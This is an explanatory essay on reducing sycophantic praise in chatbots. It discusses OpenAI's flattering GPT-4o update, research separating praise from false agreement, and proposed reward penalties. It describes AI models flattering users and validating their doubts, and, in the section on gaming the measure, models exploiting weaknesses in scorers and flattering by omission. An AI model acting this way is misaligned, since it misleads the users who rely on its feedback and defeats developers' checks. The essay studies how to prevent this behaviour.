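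A version for children aged 8 to 12 could be shorter, with easier problems and a less upsetting failure. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues told the children afterwards that the camel puzzle usually takes much longer than the two minutes they were given, and helped those who wanted to finish it.

The comparison between person praise and no praise matters most. If people chose fewer hard problems after person praise than after process praise, but no fewer than after no praise, then chatbots that call their users gifted would be missing a chance to encourage them rather than harming them. If person praise from a tutor made people less likely to choose hard problems, but the same praise from a chatbot didn't, the experiments on children would be a poor guide to AI flattery, even if they replicated well.

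## How training could target harmful praise

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

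### What went wrong with GPT-4o

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

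An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.50 and 0.90. The frank reply scores higher on the main signal alone. But if the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the total, the frank reply scores 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.725 and the flattering reply scores 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.75, so training favours flattery.

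OpenAI's first explanation for the sycophancy, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched anyway. Measuring whether people like a model is a poor way to catch flattery, since they may like the model because it flatters them.

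OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, but OpenAI conceded that stating such goals isn't enough without tests of whether models meet them.

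OpenAI treats flattery and excessive agreement as parts of one problem in both of its accounts. A developer who does the same in training may fix only one of the two behaviors.

### Why one sycophancy penalty may miss its target

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that models represent agreement and praise separately. A developer might train a model not to agree with false claims because such agreement is easy to score, but that training may not reduce the model's compliments.

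A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used simple sums and facts, such as a user claiming that 18 − 12 = 5, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without a suggestion from the user. They varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained a compliment such as "You are brilliant". For each behaviour, they then calculated a direction:

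w = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and for agreeing with a false one were almost the same (0.99). By layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07). The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both of them in every layer.

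To find out whether the model uses these directions, Vennemeyer and colleagues changed the activations h while it was replying:

h′ = h + α × w

A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less. The table shows how much α changed the intended behaviour and the largest change it caused in any other behaviour, in percentage points averaged over the layers.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
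|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Agreeing with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Agreeing with false claims | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreeing with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation is imperfect, as the last row shows, but a developer could evidently reduce one behaviour and leave most of the other in place. Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" as a single behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this worked because a direction built from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture, so steering along it changes all of them. A training penalty based on mixed examples could likewise reduce both flattery and false agreement, but it might also make the model less willing to agree with users who are right.

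But training, unlike steering, changes the model itself, and it could raise or lower compliments and false agreement together if the same replies tend to contain both. The study counted every strong compliment as sycophantic, whether or not the user deserved it, so suppressing the praise direction would probably remove deserved compliments too. The study also did not separate praise for the person from praise for the work, and we don't know whether models represent "you are gifted" differently from "this is a strong argument".

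Developers can already turn such directions into a training penalty with a linear probe, a simple detector that reads a model's activations. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, announces a paper in which Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman used probes to penalise behaviour that preference training doesn't discourage enough. A developer could use one probe for praise and another for false agreement, and weight them separately.

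Evaluations also need to score praise and pushback separately. Anthropic scored them together when it checked Claude's personal guidance, so the improvement in Claude Opus 4.7 could have come from either.

### Changing the examples and the raters

The simplest option is to change what human raters reward. *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping*, a forum post, points out that many raters are untrained and spend very little time on each answer. Developers could ask raters to judge whether the praise in a reply is accurate before they choose which reply they prefer.

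The choice of raters and questions seems to matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preference data sets, looking at conversations in which users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries, they favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, which is closer to praise, the Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 7.7 points. The data sets differ in many ways, so we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to the instructions. The researchers recommend checking that the data contain enough cases where the user needs correcting.

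When a language model does the scoring, the wording of its rubric also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised these values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A safer rubric might reward a supportive tone but state that the tone must not make the verdict on the user's work more favourable.

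Changing the ratings may not be enough, because models learn much of their sycophancy earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Before preference training, models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to follow instructions by imitating example replies. By the end of that stage, the three models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

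This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, since a badly chosen reward can still add flattery to a model that already has some. We can also learn little from it about compliments, because the three benchmarks measured whether models abandoned correct answers, echoed opinions, or validated users and accepted their framing. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for sycophancy, and the highest-scoring data sets all came from supervised fine-tuning. But they built their detector from replies that agreed or disagreed with an opinion, so it would mostly miss praise if praise has its own direction.

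Developers could edit the example replies a model is trained on, removing stock compliments and keeping praise that fits the work. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* that fine-tuning against sycophancy typically damages a model's general abilities. They propose adjusting only the parts of the model responsible for the sycophancy.

Developers could also change the input instead of the training. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, 2026) found that rewriting the user's assertions as questions reduced sycophancy more than telling the model "not to be sycophantic". For praise, the question would need careful wording, because adding "What do you think?" to a user's contribution made all four models in the SyPr study give excessive praise more often.

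### Subtracting praise from the reward

A more direct method is to lower a reply's reward when it praises too much. SyPr already provides a score for this, which adds up the excess praise X for each target, using weights λ. If R is the ordinary reward, the penalised reward R′ would be

R′ = R − k × [λ(person) × X(person) + λ(process) × X(process) + λ(outcome) × X(outcome)]

where k sets how strongly praise counts against everything else the reward measures.

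Suppose a user shares an average short story. The first reply calls her a gifted writer and the story incredibly original, then mentions that the middle drags. The second says the opening is tense and suggests cutting one of two phone calls that cover the same ground. In this invented example, the weights are 0.3 for person praise and 0.2 for the other two targets, and k is 0.5.

| | Flattering reply | Plain reply |
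|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, R | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Excess person praise | 0.7 | 0 |
| Excess process praise | 0 | 0 |
| Excess outcome praise | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weighted excess | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Penalised reward, R′ | 0.645 | 0.71 |

The penalty reverses the ranking, but only if it is strong enough. With k below about 0.28, the flattering reply would still win.

The weights determine which kind of praise the model learns to avoid, and SyPr's fitted weights reflect what looked excessive to two researchers rather than what does harm. Telling someone "you're so talented" can make a later failure harder to take even when the compliment looks fair, and praise that looks excessive can merely annoy people. Training on these weights would therefore produce a chatbot whose praise seems proportionate to those researchers but may or may not be better for its users.

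The right penalty depends on what does the harm.

| If the harm comes from | Training should penalise |
|---|---|
| Praising the person | All praise for traits, even when deserved |
| Inflated praise for insecure people | Extreme wording, even for good work |
| Agreement | Support for false claims, and one-sided evidence |
| Nothing about praise except its inaccuracy | Only praise that the work doesn't merit |

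If the story in the example were superb and its author gifted, the flattering reply might contain no excess praise and keep its reward of 0.80. Someone worried about person praise would have to subtract all of it from the reward, not just the excess.

Developers could choose better weights using an experiment that randomly assigned people to different kinds of praise. If, compared with no praise, person praise reduced the number of hard problems people chose by 0.2 standard deviations and outcome praise reduced it by 0.1, a developer could give person praise twice the weight of outcome praise. If process praise increased the number, its weight should be zero. Without such results, a developer who chooses weights is guessing which theory is right.

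### Giving the same verdict whoever wrote the work

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it. A developer could train against this without deciding how much praise anyone deserves. The assistant would assess the same essay for users who claim to be its author, its editor or a stranger who dislikes it, and training would penalise any difference between the assessments.

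Google researchers used a similar idea for factual claims. *Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy* describes how they fine-tuned models on simple made-up examples in which the correct answer contradicted the user's stated view. The models became less sycophantic without becoming less helpful overall.

A chatbot that gave 8 out of 10 to an essay that deserved 6, whoever wrote it, would avoid any penalty for inconsistency. Training would therefore also need some essays with reliable marks from experienced graders.

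This method conflicts with SyPr, which allows more praise for a beginner than for an expert who hands in the same work. A developer could resolve the conflict by having the chatbot give both the same verdict and vary only the encouragement. The chatbot could tell both writers that the dialogue is convincing but the ending is rushed, and tell only the beginner that her dialogue has improved since the last draft.

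### Rewarding what users do later

All of these methods evaluate the reply itself. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that for personal advice and long-term goals, developers should also reward later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress. For praise, the outcome might be a novelist revising her book after a rejection or a student picking a harder exercise.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such outcomes are rare, slow to arrive and hard to trace to a particular reply. Researchers call this difficulty in tracing outcomes the credit-assignment problem. If a novelist receives 300 replies before the rejection and then gives up, the developer has only one outcome by which to judge all 300. Her decision may also have depended more on the rejection letter, her job or her friends than on the replies.

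Developers could avoid part of this problem by comparing groups. They could randomly assign consenting users to versions of a chatbot that praise differently, compare how much each group revises after two months, and use the result to set the weights in the penalty. This would require far less information about each reply.

The choice of which outcome to reward matters too. A chatbot rewarded when users revise their work could learn to find fault with finished work. Persistence isn't always good for people either, and the café owner whose business loses money every month might be better off closing it.

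Some researchers already use reinforcement learning to improve feedback on writing. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on student essays, with rewards based on a rubric. Two engineers who had practised applying shared criteria preferred its feedback to the original model's, even though it was slightly shorter on average. Their preference is evidence that the feedback read better, but a stricter test would be whether students who received it wrote better second drafts.

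### Coldness and empty praise for effort

SyPr never penalises too little praise, so a model can most reliably avoid the penalty by not praising at all. Users would then lose the specific encouragement that seems to help people persist. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when their assistant was too affirming, and again when it became cold.

Training could also penalise praise that falls short of what the work deserves, but developers would first need people to label replies that are too cold. SyPr's estimates of the praise that excellent work deserves are very high and unreliable, so training a model to meet them could make it gush over every good answer.

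According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a study by Ibrahim and colleagues showed that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. AI CERTs, a certification company, puts the rise in errors at 10 to 30 percentage points. Developers who restore warmth to a model that has become too cold should check its accuracy again. But the result concerns warmth in general, so it doesn't show that each compliment makes a model less accurate, or that removing compliments would make it more accurate.

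Pushing a model towards strictness can also distort its judgment. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested how five models graded proofs when they had saved notes from earlier sessions, some favouring empathy and others rigour. Notes about empathy raised the grades that two Claude Opus models gave to flawed proofs. Notes about rigour lowered the grades that all five models gave to strong proofs. A chatbot trained to avoid flattery could undervalue good work in the same way and discourage the people who did it.

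A heavy penalty on person praise might also lead a model to replace "you're so talented" with "you clearly worked hard on this", which would only be a guess about the user's effort. Developers could reward process praise only when it names a choice visible in the user's text, such as cutting a prologue or testing a formula on a simple case. A second model could check whether the user made that choice.

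### Gaming the measure

Models in training tend to exploit weaknesses in whatever scores them. SyPr scores whole sentences, so three compliments with a strength of 0.6 count as 1.8 in separate sentences, but as 1 at most if the model puts them all in one sentence. The labelling model also makes mistakes, and training would favour any flattery that this model overlooks. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.69 for the target of the praise and 0.62 for its strength, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

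Developers could fix the problem with long sentences by scoring each compliment separately. It would be harder to stop a model from flattering by omission. A reply can contain no excess praise and still fail to mention a story's confusing ending. To detect this, developers could give the chatbot drafts with known faults and count how many it points out before and after training.

The most obvious compliments are the easiest to remove. In October 2026, Coirault reported in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort* that a research team had curbed chatbots' habit of opening with "excellent question". Many users would welcome that, but a chatbot that drops its opening compliment can still call an ordinary argument original two paragraphs later.

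### What users want, and what a chatbot would need to know about them

Users may resist any of these changes, since Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer and trust sycophantic replies. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering an opt-in mode for long-term well-being. Users could pick a role for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges them, and it would briefly explain its disagreements and let them overrule it. That respects users' choices, but those who depend most on praise may be the least likely to choose a coach, so the default setting would still matter most for them.

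If inflated praise mainly harms insecure people, a chatbot could in theory estimate each user's self-esteem and adjust its praise. It would have to build a psychological profile from private conversations, often without the user realising. Such a profile could embarrass people if it leaked, and a company could use it to sell them things. The profile would also often be wrong, because someone who calls her poem terrible may only be modest.

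The profile could make the flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Those were general profiles that didn't describe users' self-esteem, but a note that someone is insecure seems at least as likely to lead a model to reassure them.

Researchers can study self-esteem without this intrusion by giving questionnaires to volunteers, and developers can use the results to choose one default for everyone. Plain, specific praise would be a cautious choice because it protects insecure users without identifying them. Confident users might lose a little, since in the drawing experiment children with high self-esteem took on harder pictures after inflated praise than after plain praise.
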